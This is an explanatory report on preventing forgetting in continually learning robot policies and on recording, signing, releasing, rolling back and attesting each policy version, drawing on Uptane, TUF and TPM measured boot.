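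Experience replay prevented the collapse. The training program keeps a sample of old recordings and mixes it into the training for each new task. In the main experiment, about one batch in five came from the old recordings. While the policy learned its fifth one-arm task, the program kept only 25 demonstrations of each earlier one.

Replay also did better than training on all the tasks together from the start for the same number of steps. Zhu, Hong and colleagues think tasks interfere when a network learns them all at once. On the one-arm tasks, however, nearly all the gap comes from the button task, on which the mixed policy scored 33.3. On the other four, it averaged 94.9, against 96.5 with replay. Every run used the same random seed, so replay's advantage over mixed training is much less certain than the collapse without replay.

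#### How much to replay

A small store was enough to keep backward transfer positive. It was +1.50 with a store equal to 20% of one task's recordings, and +0.25 with 2%. For tasks with 500 recordings, 2% leaves two recordings of each earlier task by the time training reaches the fifth. With 0.2%, which leaves one, backward transfer fell to −8.95.

The share of training batches drawn from old recordings mattered more. Backward transfer was −21.1 at 5%, −8.75 at 10%, +1.50 at 20% and +8.68 at 50%. But the policy learned new tasks less well at 50%, so the team chose 20%.

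That setting failed when the team alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks in a single sequence of ten. Training on a one-arm task taught the policy to keep the other arm still, which damaged the two-arm skills. After the team raised the share of replay to 30% and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm recordings, backward transfer over the whole sequence was −2.7. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that one replay setting will protect earlier skills whatever the robot learns next.

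#### One scale for every task

The normalization statistics from the first section, which convert the network's outputs into physical movements, also affect forgetting. Suppose a joint ranges from −40° to 40° in one task's recordings and from −90° to 90° in another's. If each task has its own statistics, a position of 20° is 0.5 in the first task and about 0.22 in the second. The network has to learn two numbers for the same position, so what it learned in one task is harder to reuse in the other.

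Zhu, Hong and colleagues compared three arrangements: training and testing each task with its own statistics, using the first task's statistics for everything, and training each task with its own statistics but testing it with the first task's. Using the first task's statistics throughout worked best for both one-arm and two-arm tasks, but this depends on the first task's movements covering enough of the range that later tasks need. Statistics from a small wrist movement, for example, would give the network a poor scale for folding a T-shirt.

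### Are large pretrained models resistant to forgetting?

Two months earlier, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had published *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, whose title seems to contradict these results. They trained two VLAs, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. For comparison, they trained three much smaller networks from scratch.

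With about 20% of each old task's data available for replay, the VLAs forgot almost nothing. On average, π0 gained 1.6 percentage points on old tasks and GR00T lost 2.7, while the small networks lost 13 to 25. With only 2% of the data available, the VLAs lost 12 and 18 points across three of the four task groups, and the small networks lost about 50 across the same three.

Without replay, the resistance to forgetting disappeared. π0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75 on the tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket. On the most varied group of tasks, they lost 56 and 76. The real arms lost 81 and 69 points. The two studies average forgetting slightly differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both studies found severe forgetting without replay and very little with enough of it.

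Zhu, Hong and colleagues nevertheless argue that simulation studies make VLAs look more robust than they are. They suspect that the simulated tasks are too alike, that the pretraining data may have included those tasks, and that researchers computed the action statistics from the whole sequence of tasks, including those the robot had not yet reached.

The similarity of the tasks matters. In one LIBERO group, all ten tasks are to pick up the same black bowl from different places and put it on a plate. When Liu, Kim and colleagues replayed 2% of the old data, GR00T lost 12 points on the grocery tasks but 53 on the most varied group. A real robot that folds, presses and pushes may well need more replay than one that only moves bowls. But similarity did not protect the VLAs when there was no replay.

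Overlap with pretraining data explains less of the low forgetting. Liu, Kim and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that started from a model pretrained on images and language, with no robot data. It could hardly have memorised LIBERO's demonstrations in pretraining, yet it lost only 1.6 points with 20% replay. With very little replay, the version pretrained on robot data forgot less, and overlap, general experience with robots, or both may have helped.

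Statistics from the whole sequence, including future tasks, would give the network one scale that suits every task. The real-robot study got good results with the first task's statistics, which require no knowledge of future tasks, but it did not compare them with whole-sequence statistics. Rerunning the LIBERO sequences with only the first task's statistics would show how much the choice matters. Using whole-sequence statistics can't explain why VLAs forgot so much in simulation without replay, since any advantage should have helped them there too.

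Knowing whether an update's training replayed the old tasks is therefore more useful to an operator than knowing the model's size.

A lost skill may also be quick to relearn. When π0 had lost a task after learning the next one, it regained its best performance on the lost task in 6% to 11% of the original training time. A small network needed between a third and nearly twice the original time. Liu, Kim and colleagues conclude that the VLA had kept much of the knowledge. However, the quick recovery used the task's full set of demonstrations, so it only helps operators who still have them.

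### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Hu and colleagues avoided most forgetting without replay by training a VLA in simulation on one task after another with reinforcement learning. On one group of tasks, it lost 0.3 points on earlier tasks, while the same model trained by imitation lost 78.7. Average success at the end was 81.2% with reinforcement learning and 29.9% with imitation.

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning affect existing skills differently because their training examples come from different sources. Suppose a policy grasps a cup by the rim in 60% of attempts and by the handle in 40%, and almost never from below. If new demonstrations show grasps from below, imitation learning has to make a very unlikely movement common, which requires a large change in the weights that can disturb other skills. Reinforcement learning uses the policy's own attempts, which are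 nearly all rim and handle grasps. If the handle works better, training shifts some probability from the rim to the handle, so the policy moves away from its old behaviour in small steps. However, it will rarely discover the grasp from below.

Reinforcement learning alone did not keep forgetting low. The team had also restricted training to a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the network's large tables of weights. Each table *W*₀ stays fixed, training changes only two thin tables *B* and *A*, and the robot uses *W*₀ + *BA*. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. When the team trained all the weights directly, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points. Replacing the VLA with a small network raised it to 11.4 points, which understates the damage because the small network's average success fell from about 67% to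 13%.

*VLA-OPD* (Zhong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the source of the examples matters. In simulation, the robot made its own attempts, and a stronger policy scored every movement. The robot improved on its target tasks and largely kept the skills it was not practising. With ordinary imitation, two of those skills fell almost to zero. Because the stronger policy scored every movement, the benefit seems to come from the robot learning from its own attempts rather than from the sparse rewards of trial and error.

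There is less evidence from real robots. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm four tasks. For each recorded image, the model proposed eight possible movements, and the training program rewarded those closest to the human demonstration. Forgetting was 6.1 points with this method and 18.3 with imitation. But both versions replayed five demonstrations of each old task, and the arm made no physical attempts during training.

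AgiBot's fleet learns from physical attempts, but it also mixes old and new recordings in roughly equal parts. Its gains in one afternoon, described in the previous section, were on the eight tasks the robots were practising, so they don't show what happened to any other skill.

#### When nobody kept the old recordings

An operator who wants to teach a robot something new usually has no demonstrations of what it could already do, because the manufacturer kept them. Shrivastava and colleagues designed a method for this situation that estimates how important each weight is to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Earlier methods used a fixed penalty, which is hard to set because the robot forgets if it is too weak and can't learn if it is too strong. The new method keeps raising the penalty while the weights are too far from their old values.

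In simulation, after learning three new tasks, the policy still succeeded at the first in 84.0% of attempts. It never succeeded at that task with any of the five other methods that used no old recordings. The method needs a file of importance values for the original skills, which the manufacturer would have to supply with the robot. Without that file or the old recordings, teaching a robot at the customer's site risks damaging its existing skills.

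### Should a robot in service keep learning?

These methods reduce the damage, but someone still has to decide whether the policy should change during service or only between releases.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system to find a perfect policy and a trustworthy reward signal is still available after delivery. A program that plays perfect checkers doesn't meet the first condition and can safely stay as it is. Where both conditions hold, no policy the system can find is best in every situation, so a system that settles on one performs worse than it could.

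The world also keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues point out that even an industrial arm repeating one movement, in conditions that seem constant, drifts in accuracy as its joints wear. People also come to want different things from a system, situations arise that its training didn't include, and its own actions change its surroundings. A frozen policy gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, and then it starts getting worse again.

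In one experiment, a learning program applied torque to a simulated pendulum to swing its rod upright and hold it there. The pendulum's hinge gradually rusted. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers froze a copy of the program's policy. The program itself kept learning and held the rod up as friction grew, but the frozen copies failed because they had not learned to push hard enough.

The commercial examples are software services. Cursor, a programming tool, retrains its code-suggestion model on users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. With this retraining, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn while in use, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

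A bad movement can break a phone or someone's finger, whereas a bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time. The pendulum has a single task, so it cannot show forgetting, and its reward is always correct. Continued learning can also hide a fault. If a policy learns to push harder as a joint stiffens, the robot still does its work, and the operator may not notice the problem until the joint seizes.

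#### The case for freezing

When a policy is frozen, the robot keeps running the version that passed the tests. Suppose a robot has ten skills, and a careful test takes 50 two-minute attempts at each. One round of tests takes almost 17 hours. If the policy changes every two hours, as the model behind Cursor's suggestions does, the robot will no longer be running the tested version when the round ends.

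Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy isn't safe either, because it deteriorates or needs people to step in. They recommend constantly monitoring a learning system and keeping a fallback policy ready. Their answer is reasonable where failures do little harm and show up quickly, but weaker where even one failure is unacceptable, because monitoring detects a bad movement only after the robot has begun it.

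Their argument doesn't resolve the problem of forgetting. A robot earns rewards only for the jobs it does. If a warehouse arm handles cardboard boxes for a month, its reward can rise every day while its skill with glass bottles fades, much as the real arm lost its skill with the cup while it learned to push the box. Replay protects that skill only if the stored experience includes bottles. The reward therefore has to be trustworthy for every skill the operator relies on, including those the robot seldom uses.

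#### Which robots suit which approach

The case for constant learning is strongest for a fleet of similar robots that do a few tasks hundreds of times a day, behind a fence, with a reliable check on each result. Sorting parcels is a good example if a scanner confirms that each parcel reached the right chute and dropping one does little harm. The products change every week, so a policy that stops learning in spring may be out of date by autumn.

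Freezing suits a robot that works close to people, has many rarely used skills, or gets little reliable feedback. A household robot usually meets all three conditions. Behdin and colleagues themselves note that a robot vacuum cleaner gets only sporadic feedback in a home and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. The owner of a frozen robot should replace a worn wheel, because the robot won't adapt to it.

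Many factories fall between these cases. On a phone-packing line, the manufacturer can collect the robots' experience all week, retrain the policy with replay over the weekend and release the new version only after testing every skill. The robots repeat some mistakes until the next release, as the espresso robots of Amin and colleagues did between rounds. If one task changes too fast for weekly releases, the manufacturer can freeze the main policy and train a small correction network on that task alone. This training cannot overwrite the robot's other skills as long as the robot switches the correction off for all other work.

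## Recording, approving and undoing each version

A factory that retrains its phone-packing policy every weekend produces about fifty versions a year. If the robots start crushing boxes in June, someone needs to know which version they ran in May, what else has changed since then, and whether the May version would still work. The answers depend on a manifest, a signed list of everything that determines the robots' behaviour, with a version and a hash for each item.

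### A manifest for one robot

The table shows a manifest for an invented warehouse arm, with each hash cut to its first four characters.

| Item | What it includes | Version | Hash | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Image preparation, conversion of movements, libraries | 4.2.1 | 9c41 | Brandt (manufacturer) |
| Weights | Main policy and any correction network | 118 | e07b | Brandt (manufacturer) |
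| Normalization statistics | Lowest and highest value of each joint | 118 | 51da | Brandt (manufacturer) |
| Settings | Speed, grip force, steps per action chunk | 23 | a6f0 | Moreau (operator) |
| Calibration | Joint zeros, camera positions | 9 | 3b92 | Moreau (operator) |
| Instructions | Task wording and any text the software adds | 14 | d815 | Moreau (operator) |
| Memory | Maps, preferences, saved corrections | Copy of 30 November | 70ce | Moreau (operator) |
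| Safety software | Caps on speed and force | 2.0 | 4fa3 | Brandt (manufacturer) |

The names help distinguish a designed update from unintended reprogramming. If the settings file has a new hash that Moreau never approved, someone or something else changed the file.

The hash for the weights should come from the file the robot loads. Manufacturers often round a policy's weights to fit on a small computer, and the rounded copy has a different hash and may move the arm slightly differently. The code entry should include the libraries and the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Sjoerd van der Zwaan, whose company Solid Sands sells compiler tests, warned in March 2026 that a compiler's optimizations can alter numerical results in ways that are invisible in the application.

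Memory is the difficult item because the robot writes to it all day, so a hash taken on Monday won't match on Tuesday. The operator can approve a starting copy and a list of the people and programs allowed to add to the memory, then save a dated copy every night.

Uptane, a standard for securing software updates in road vehicles, offers a model for collecting such records. A vehicle contains many small computers. Each one signs a report with the name, length and hashes of its installed software, the time, and a number that changes with every update cycle, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. The vehicle's main computer combines the reports into a signed manifest and sends it to the manufacturer. A robot with separate computers for the policy, the motors and the safety controller could do the same.

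The record should also include repairs. When a mechanic replaces one of a car's computers, the new part has a different key, which can look like an attack. Uptane's *Best Practices* therefore recommends giving authorised mechanics a way to report the change. A technician who replaces a robot's wrist camera should likewise record the new part and its calibration. Uptane also recommends letting automated programs read the database and add records, but not alter or delete existing ones. An intruder who takes over such a program then can't erase the history.

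### Hashes and signatures

A common hashing method, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. For a file containing only the word "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h changes one of the file's 40 bits, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. The chance that two different files share a hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so if the hash of the weights on the arm matches the one in the manifest, the weights are bit-for-bit identical to those recorded.

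A different hash shows that the files differ, but not whether the robot will behave differently. LeRobot, an open-source software library for robot learning, used to store normalization statistics inside the weights file and now stores them separately. LeRobot's *Backward compatibility* provides a script that moves them out of older models. Running the script gives the weights file a new hash, but the arm should move exactly as before because the same conversion now takes place elsewhere. But one wrong number in a statistics file can send a joint to 45° instead of 20°.

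Hashes alone don't stop an intruder, who can replace the weights and write the new hash into the manifest. A digital signature prevents this with a pair of keys: a private key that only the signer has, and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Here is one common method with very small numbers. Suppose the hash of the whole manifest is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key consists of 3 and 33.

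- To sign, the manufacturer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- To check it, the robot calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the robot accepts the manifest.

If an intruder edits the manifest and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the robot rejects the manifest. To sign the edited version, the intruder would need the private key. The key in this example, 7, is small enough to find by trial and error, so real keys of this type use numbers with more than 600 digits.

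A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed the list and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the policy is good, or that the files were clean when the manufacturer signed them. Uptane explicitly excludes malware hidden in a trusted package from its scope.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common signature format for AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together. This suits robots, whose weights and statistics have to match. The signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

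The software for creating and checking these signatures is ready for use. OpenSSF has released version 1.0, and version 1.1.1 of *Model Signing* also supports keys stored on hardware devices. IBM's *Signature verification* shows customers how to check Granite models with this software. IBM warns them to first make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, so a robot manufacturer should keep logs and maps out of the signed folder.

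In June 2025, the format still lacked standard fields for a model's version and the sources of its training data, though Maruseac and colleagues' working group planned to add them. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a working document that has not become a standard, proposes signed records for training data, weights and deployed models. A robot manufacturer that wants to record who approved a policy, or which version it came from, will probably have to define those fields itself.

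### What to record when the robot learns

If a policy keeps learning, its manifest shows what the robot is running but not how the policy developed. The record for each version therefore needs to include its parent version, the training data, the training code and its settings, and the range of change that someone approved in advance.

In AgiBot's fleet, the general model π0.5 was trained first to imitate human demonstrations and then on the full set of recordings. Every version produced during service descends from the resulting model. If someone later finds that a batch of the demonstrations was faulty, all of these versions are suspect. A fault in recordings from one afternoon of service makes only the versions trained after that afternoon suspect.

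The store of experience grows while the robots work, so a date is too vague to identify the data used to train a version. AgiBot's system numbers successive snapshots of the store instead. Before each training step, all the training computers wait until they have the same snapshot. An invented record for version 118 could read "parent 117, snapshots 5,210 to 5,236, training code 2.3, 50 steps".

AgiBot sends only the policy to its robots and keeps the critic, the network that scores movements during training, on the central computers. Two fleets with identical policies but different critics would soon behave differently as training continued, so the record should also include the critic's hash.

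The manufacturer may not be able to rebuild version 118 exactly, even from a complete record, because training uses randomly chosen examples. Keeping a copy of every version a robot has used is safer. The copies need not take much space. In AgiBot's system, only about 300 million weights change during service, so at two bytes per weight, each version takes 0.6 gigabytes and an afternoon with 50 versions takes 30 gigabytes.

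### Approving each version or the learning process

With weekly releases, a named person can look at each version's test results and sign it. This becomes impractical when a new version appears every few minutes. A test of 20 four-minute attempts at each of eight tasks would take 40 minutes, even if all 16 of AgiBot's robots shared the work. The robots would do no other work during that time, and eight newer versions could appear, at about one every five minutes. To approve every version, the manufacturer would have to release fewer of them, which would slow the learning.

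The alternative is to approve the learning process once, with limits, and let a program release any version that stays within them. There is an official precedent in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) lets the manufacturer of a device with AI software submit a plan together with the device. The plan sets out the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change it describes. The final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

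A similar plan for a warehouse arm might allow training to change only the small network that produces movements, and only for three named tasks. Every version would have to pass an automatic test, and any failure would stop further releases. Nobody would review each version individually, so the approval would catch only the problems that the plan's limits cover. An arm that learned to set boxes down harder, for example, would pass every check unless the plan limited how hard a box may land.

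Fast releases also weaken the protection that signing keys provide. In Uptane, people sign new software with keys they keep offline, typically every two weeks or every month. An automated server with online keys then chooses software for each vehicle. If a vehicle's computers check both signatures, an intruder who takes over the server can choose only among files that people have signed. A policy that changes every five minutes leaves no time for people to sign each version, so the server's signature has to be enough. Uptane permits this for files that a server creates on demand and suggests having several servers sign the same file with separate keys. For security-critical computers, it recommends the slower process of signing with offline keys. A robot manufacturer could likewise sign the policy automatically and have people sign the safety software.

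#### Limits that a computer can prove

Some researchers set the limits on the weights themselves. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region around the current weights in which every version provably meets a written specification. Any update that stays inside the region therefore meets the specification, whatever data or training method produced it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to policies that learn by trial and error. It collects examples of safe behaviour, uses them to calculate the region, and then lets the policy learn a new task. If the region allows a weight between 0.40 and 0.45 and a training step moves it to 0.47, the program sets it back to 0.45.

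This suits fast releases because the slow calculation happens only once, and correcting each new version takes little time. But the guarantee in *SafeAdapt* covers safety in the original task, not the one the robot learns next. It also covers only the weights, so someone could still replace the normalization statistics while the weights stay inside the region. A specification such as "do not damage the goods" is also hard to express in a form that a computer can prove for a policy that works from camera images.

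Combining the two kinds of approval seems sensible for most operators. The manufacturer can approve a learning process for a small fenced fleet, where versions may change every few minutes, and have a person approve each version that goes to customers.

### Releasing a version

The Update Framework (TUF) is a general design for secure software updates, and Uptane is a more specialised one for vehicles. The Linux Foundation hosts both, TUF through its Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The latest Uptane standard, version 2.1.0, dates from June 2023. It mentions drones and medical devices as other possible uses, but a company that uses it for warehouse arms will have to adapt it.

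#### Before installation

The robot or its update server first checks the signature and compares the hashes of the downloaded files with the signed list. For files that come from a supplier, Uptane recommends checking the hashes through a separate channel, even if the normal one seems secure. For example, the supplier can read the hashes out on a video call.

A valid signature doesn't show that a version is current, because old versions have valid signatures too. In a rollback attack, an intruder offers the robot an old, correctly signed version with a known security hole. To prevent this, Uptane gives each file a release counter. A robot that has installed a file with counter 7 refuses a replacement with counter 6. TUF's *Security* describes two related attacks. In a freeze attack, the intruder keeps presenting files the robot already has, which prevents it from detecting a newer version.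 In a mix-and-match attack, the robot receives genuine files that were never released together, such as the weights of version 118 with the statistics of version 117.

TUF and Uptane use four kinds of signed information against these attacks:

| Signed information | What it contains | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the files | Installing an altered file |
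| Snapshot | Which lists of files belong together | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new exists, with an expiry date | Hiding a new release indefinitely |
| Root | Which keys are valid for each purpose | Continued use of a stolen key |

Uptane also recommends listing the hardware models each file fits. For robots, this would catch a statistics file meant for an arm with different joints, as long as the manufacturer gives the two arms different identifiers.

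#### Tests on stored data

Next, the manufacturer runs the new policy on recorded camera images and compares its movements with those of the old policy. This is fast and breaks nothing. However, the recorded images don't change with the new policy's movements, so if the policy moves the gripper two centimetres further left, the next image still shows the old position. The test can therefore rule out a bad version, but a version that passes may still not work.

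Results should be broken down by the kind of failure that matters. Suppose a robot is tested on 80 cardboard boxes and 20 glass bottles. The old policy handles 72 boxes and 18 bottles correctly, a total of 90. The new one handles all 80 boxes but only 14 bottles correctly, a total of 94. The overall score rises, but so does the share of mishandled bottles, from 10% to 30%.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a method for catching such losses in language models that providers update without notice. The customer writes down minimum requirements, groups tests by risk, and blocks an update if any group falls short. The researchers ran 25 prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, three to five times each. Results for login and database functions were stable across models, but tasks that required strictly formatted output often went wrong. One database function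 passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one test the next day, although the model's name had not changed. The study was small, and the researchers chose their thresholds by intuition. Still, an operator whose robot runs a policy in the cloud has much the same problem and could use the same method.

#### From a few robots to the fleet

Uptane recommends installing an update on reserved test vehicles before it goes to customers. *PS.4*, part of a software security framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly recommends releasing updates in stages and preferably letting customers control them. A warehouse with 40 arms might update two first, ten after a week, and then the rest. The first two should handle the full range of goods, because a problem with bottles won't show up on arms that handle only cardboard boxes.

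A program can pause the release if dropped boxes exceed a limit, but it shouldn't restart the release when the number falls again. Dataplicity, which sells software for managing fleets of devices, gives this advice because automatic resumption can spread a faulty version before anyone understands what went wrong. Before the release continues, someone should know what failed, on which robots, and out of how many attempts.

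Installations can also fail halfway. Uptane doesn't guarantee that a set of files installs completely or not at all, so a robot could end up with new weights and old statistics. If all the robot's computers have enough storage, they can keep the old files, confirm that the new ones have arrived, and switch together. The documentation for SWUpdate, an open-source update program, describes another safeguard, in which the startup program counts failed attempts to start new software and returns to the old copy when the count reaches a limit. This catches software that fails to start, but not a policy that starts normally and then crushes boxes.

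Operators of large fleets may want to be able to veto updates. With Uptane, a vehicle rental company can require its own signature as well as the manufacturer's before its vehicles install an update. The same arrangement would let a warehouse test each update before its robots install it, but it would delay urgent security fixes if nobody at the warehouse was available to sign.

### Rolling back

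Rollback means returning the robot to an earlier approved version. It can conflict with the protection against old software, because a robot that rejects old versions will also reject one its operator wants to restore. Uptane recommends raising the release counter when it is critical that nobody reinstall the older software, for example after fixing a security hole. The robot can still switch between versions with the same counter. To restore a version from before the counter was raised, the manufacturer has to use its offline keys to sign the old files again with a higher counter. An operator should find out in advance how long that takes, including outside working hours.

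The old files also have to be kept. Uptane recommends storing a copy of every released file and its hash on a separate offline system, along with a copy of the database that records what each vehicle has installed.

#### Why the old weights may not be enough

Restoring the weights brings back the old behaviour only if everything they depend on is compatible.

Calibration is a common obstacle. LeRobot once changed its scale for joint positions from degrees to a range of −100 to 100, and also moved the zero position for two of its arms. If a joint can turn from −120° to 120°, a policy trained before the change outputs 45 to move it to 45°, but on the new scale 45 corresponds to 54°. The arm then misses the box even though the policy's weights are exactly the ones that were approved.

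Saved corrections can cause similar trouble when an old policy is restored. For example, a new policy might grip bottles two centimetres too low. A worker tells the robot, which stores an upward correction of two centimetres. If the manufacturer then restores the old policy, which gripped at the right height, the stored correction makes the robot grip two centimetres too high.

The old software may also be unable to read what the new software has saved. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri reports that a change in how programs store or exchange data is the most common reason Amazon's teams can't roll back. Amazon avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. For a robot's map, the first release would read both the old and new formats but still write the old one. After a few days without problems, the second release would start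 writing the new format. The manufacturer could then go back from the second release to the first, though not to anything earlier.

In a fleet that learns, a rollback can fail within minutes if the central program keeps training. The program sends out another version descended from the bad one, and the robots load it after their next attempt. Stopping the training, restoring the old policy and starting again may not help either, because the store still holds the experience that led to the bad behaviour and the critic still gives that behaviour high scores. The manufacturer therefore has to restore the policy, the critic and the numbered snapshot of the experience together, and keep the harmful recordings out of later snapshots.

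#### Carrying out a rollback

Before restoring anything, the operator turns off the robot's learning and automatic updates and saves a copy of its current state, which an investigator may need later. The technician then restores all the files listed in one manifest. If someone has replaced a part since that version was saved, the old joint zeros or camera positions would be wrong for the new part, so the technician recalibrates the robot instead of reusing them and saves the new calibration in the format the old software expects. The operator compares the restored files' hashes with those in the manifest, then tests the robot at low speed before it goes back to work.

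Amazon rehearses rollbacks before a release. In a test environment, its engineers install the new version on about half the servers, then on all of them, and then restore the old version, with enough time at each stage for every function to run. A robot manufacturer could do the same with a few test arms that share a map and a store of experience. The arms should save new maps and corrections while they run the new version, because a rollback that works on a freshly installed robot may fail on one that has been in service for a month.

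## Proving what software the robot is running

A robot's own software displays the version number on its screen, so an intruder can replace the weights and leave the old number showing. A hash that the robot computes is no more reliable, because altered software can return the expected value without reading the weights file.

A technician can check a robot's software by removing the disk and reading it on a clean computer. That is practical for one arm under suspicion, but not for forty arms every morning. Attestation allows a remote check by providing a report of what software a machine has loaded, signed with a key held in protected hardware. Software on the robot can request a report, but it can't read the key or erase the measurements of loaded software that the hardware has already recorded.

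### Measuring each program before it starts

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document. The robot produces evidence about itself, and a verifier, typically a program on another computer, compares that evidence with approved values. The operator's systems then use the result to decide what the robot may do.

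The evidence begins with a root of trust, a component that everything else depends on and that an intruder cannot easily change. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, and only then runs it. The boot loader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for applications. The order matters because a program already running could interfere with its own measurement.

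The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a protected chip, stores the results in registers. No program can write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, an operation that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source startup program, defines as

new value = H(old value ‖ H(data)).

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. The robot also keeps an event log, a plain list of what it measured.

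To request a report, the verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the register values together with that number, so the verifier will reject a copy of an earlier report. The verifier also needs to know which key belongs to which robot. Otherwise, it could mistake a healthy robot's report for one from a compromised robot.

A TPM does not measure anything itself, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so another component has to send it measurements. The measurement chain in TianoCore's documentation covers the startup program and operating system loading, but not a policy. A robot manufacturer has to add a step where software already in the chain hashes the weights, normalization statistics and settings before loading them. Without that step, a robot with a swapped weights file can pass the check.

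A robot may also lack the necessary hardware. The *Measured Boot* documentation for U-Boot, a boot loader for small built-in computers, lists a hardware TPM among the requirements, and a software update can't add this chip to a robot built without one. Secure boot, which manufacturers often advertise, stops a computer from starting software without a valid signature, but it doesn't by itself give the operator a report of what started.

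### An altered weights file

An example with small numbers shows how the register exposes a change. Suppose measurements and register values have two digits, and the register starts at 0. Extending the register means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the measurement and keeping the last two digits. An intruder has altered the weights on an arm, so the measurement of the weights is 62 instead of 16.

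| Item, in order of loading | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement on the altered arm | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Operating system | 58 | 19 | 58 | 19 |
| Robot software | 41 | 74 | 41 | 74 |
| Weights | 16 | 34 | 62 | 80 |

The verifier sends the number 8,163 and receives a signed report containing 8,163 and the register value 80. It expected a register value of 34, so the arm fails the check. To find the reason, the verifier recalculates the register value from the event log. The result is also 80, so the log matches what the chip recorded. The last line of the log has 62 where the approved list has 16.

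The intruder could edit the log so that its last line reads 16. The calculation would then give 34, which contradicts the signed 80.

A more capable intruder might alter the operating system so that it submits 16 as the measurement of the weights, whatever the file contains. But the boot loader has already measured the altered operating system. If that measurement is 90 instead of 58, the register goes from 23 to 51, then 98, and finally 2.

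The intruder could also try to repair the register by adding one more measurement. In this toy version, a measurement of 74 would turn 80 back into 34. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement.

A failed check does not prove an intrusion, because a technician may have installed a legitimate update before anyone added its hash to the approved list. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that develops the TPM standard, points out that results logged where nobody looks don't improve security. A warehouse could, for instance, make work depend on the check by sending an arm no jobs until it passes.

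### Large files and graphics processors

Hashing a very large model every time a machine starts can take too long. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, note that weights files can exceed 100 gigabytes and recommend authenticated encryption instead of hashing. This stores a short check value with the encrypted file, and decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit. A key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation, and the machine records the result as evidence.

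Most robots don't need this for speed. A VLA with 3 to 7 billion weights takes up 6 to 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would take 6 to 14 seconds. A manufacturer may still prefer encryption because it also hides the weights. One use of attestation that Birkholz and colleagues list is protecting a model from the customer who bought the device. An operator could then get proof of which weights are running without being able to examine them.

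The policy's calculations usually run on a graphics processor, which has its own built-in software and memory. Spina and colleagues therefore ask for a second report, signed with a key from the graphics processor's manufacturer. It lists the processor's model, the versions of its built-in software and driver, and whether memory encryption is on. The random number in this report must be computed from the same inputs as the one in the main processor's report, so that nobody can combine reports from two different machines. A machine with eight graphics processors needs eight such reports, and the whole machine fails the check if any one of them fails.

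Their examples are NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which are data-centre products, and they describe the technology as still changing and different from one manufacturer to the next. An operator therefore can't assume that the small computer inside a robot supports it. The second report covers the processor but not the policy, so the weights still need to be measured separately.

### Policies that run in the cloud

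Attestation matters even more for a policy that runs on a server in somebody else's data centre, because the operator can't take the disk out. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, written for the company's language-model customers, describes how this already works for text. Before sending anything to the server, a small program on the customer's side confirms that the server's evidence comes from genuine hardware, that the measured software matches approved values, and that the evidence is fresh. Freshness comes from a new random number on AMD processors and from a signed token that expires after a few minutes on Intel processors.

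The program also checks that the key it uses for encryption belongs to the measured server. Otherwise an intruder could pass on a genuine report from a healthy server while reading the customer's data on another machine. If any check fails, the program refuses to connect.

Cohere's app also shows customers a green shield, but Cohere describes it as "informational", and nothing ties it to the server that handled a particular request. A green tick in a robot manufacturer's app would have the same limitation.

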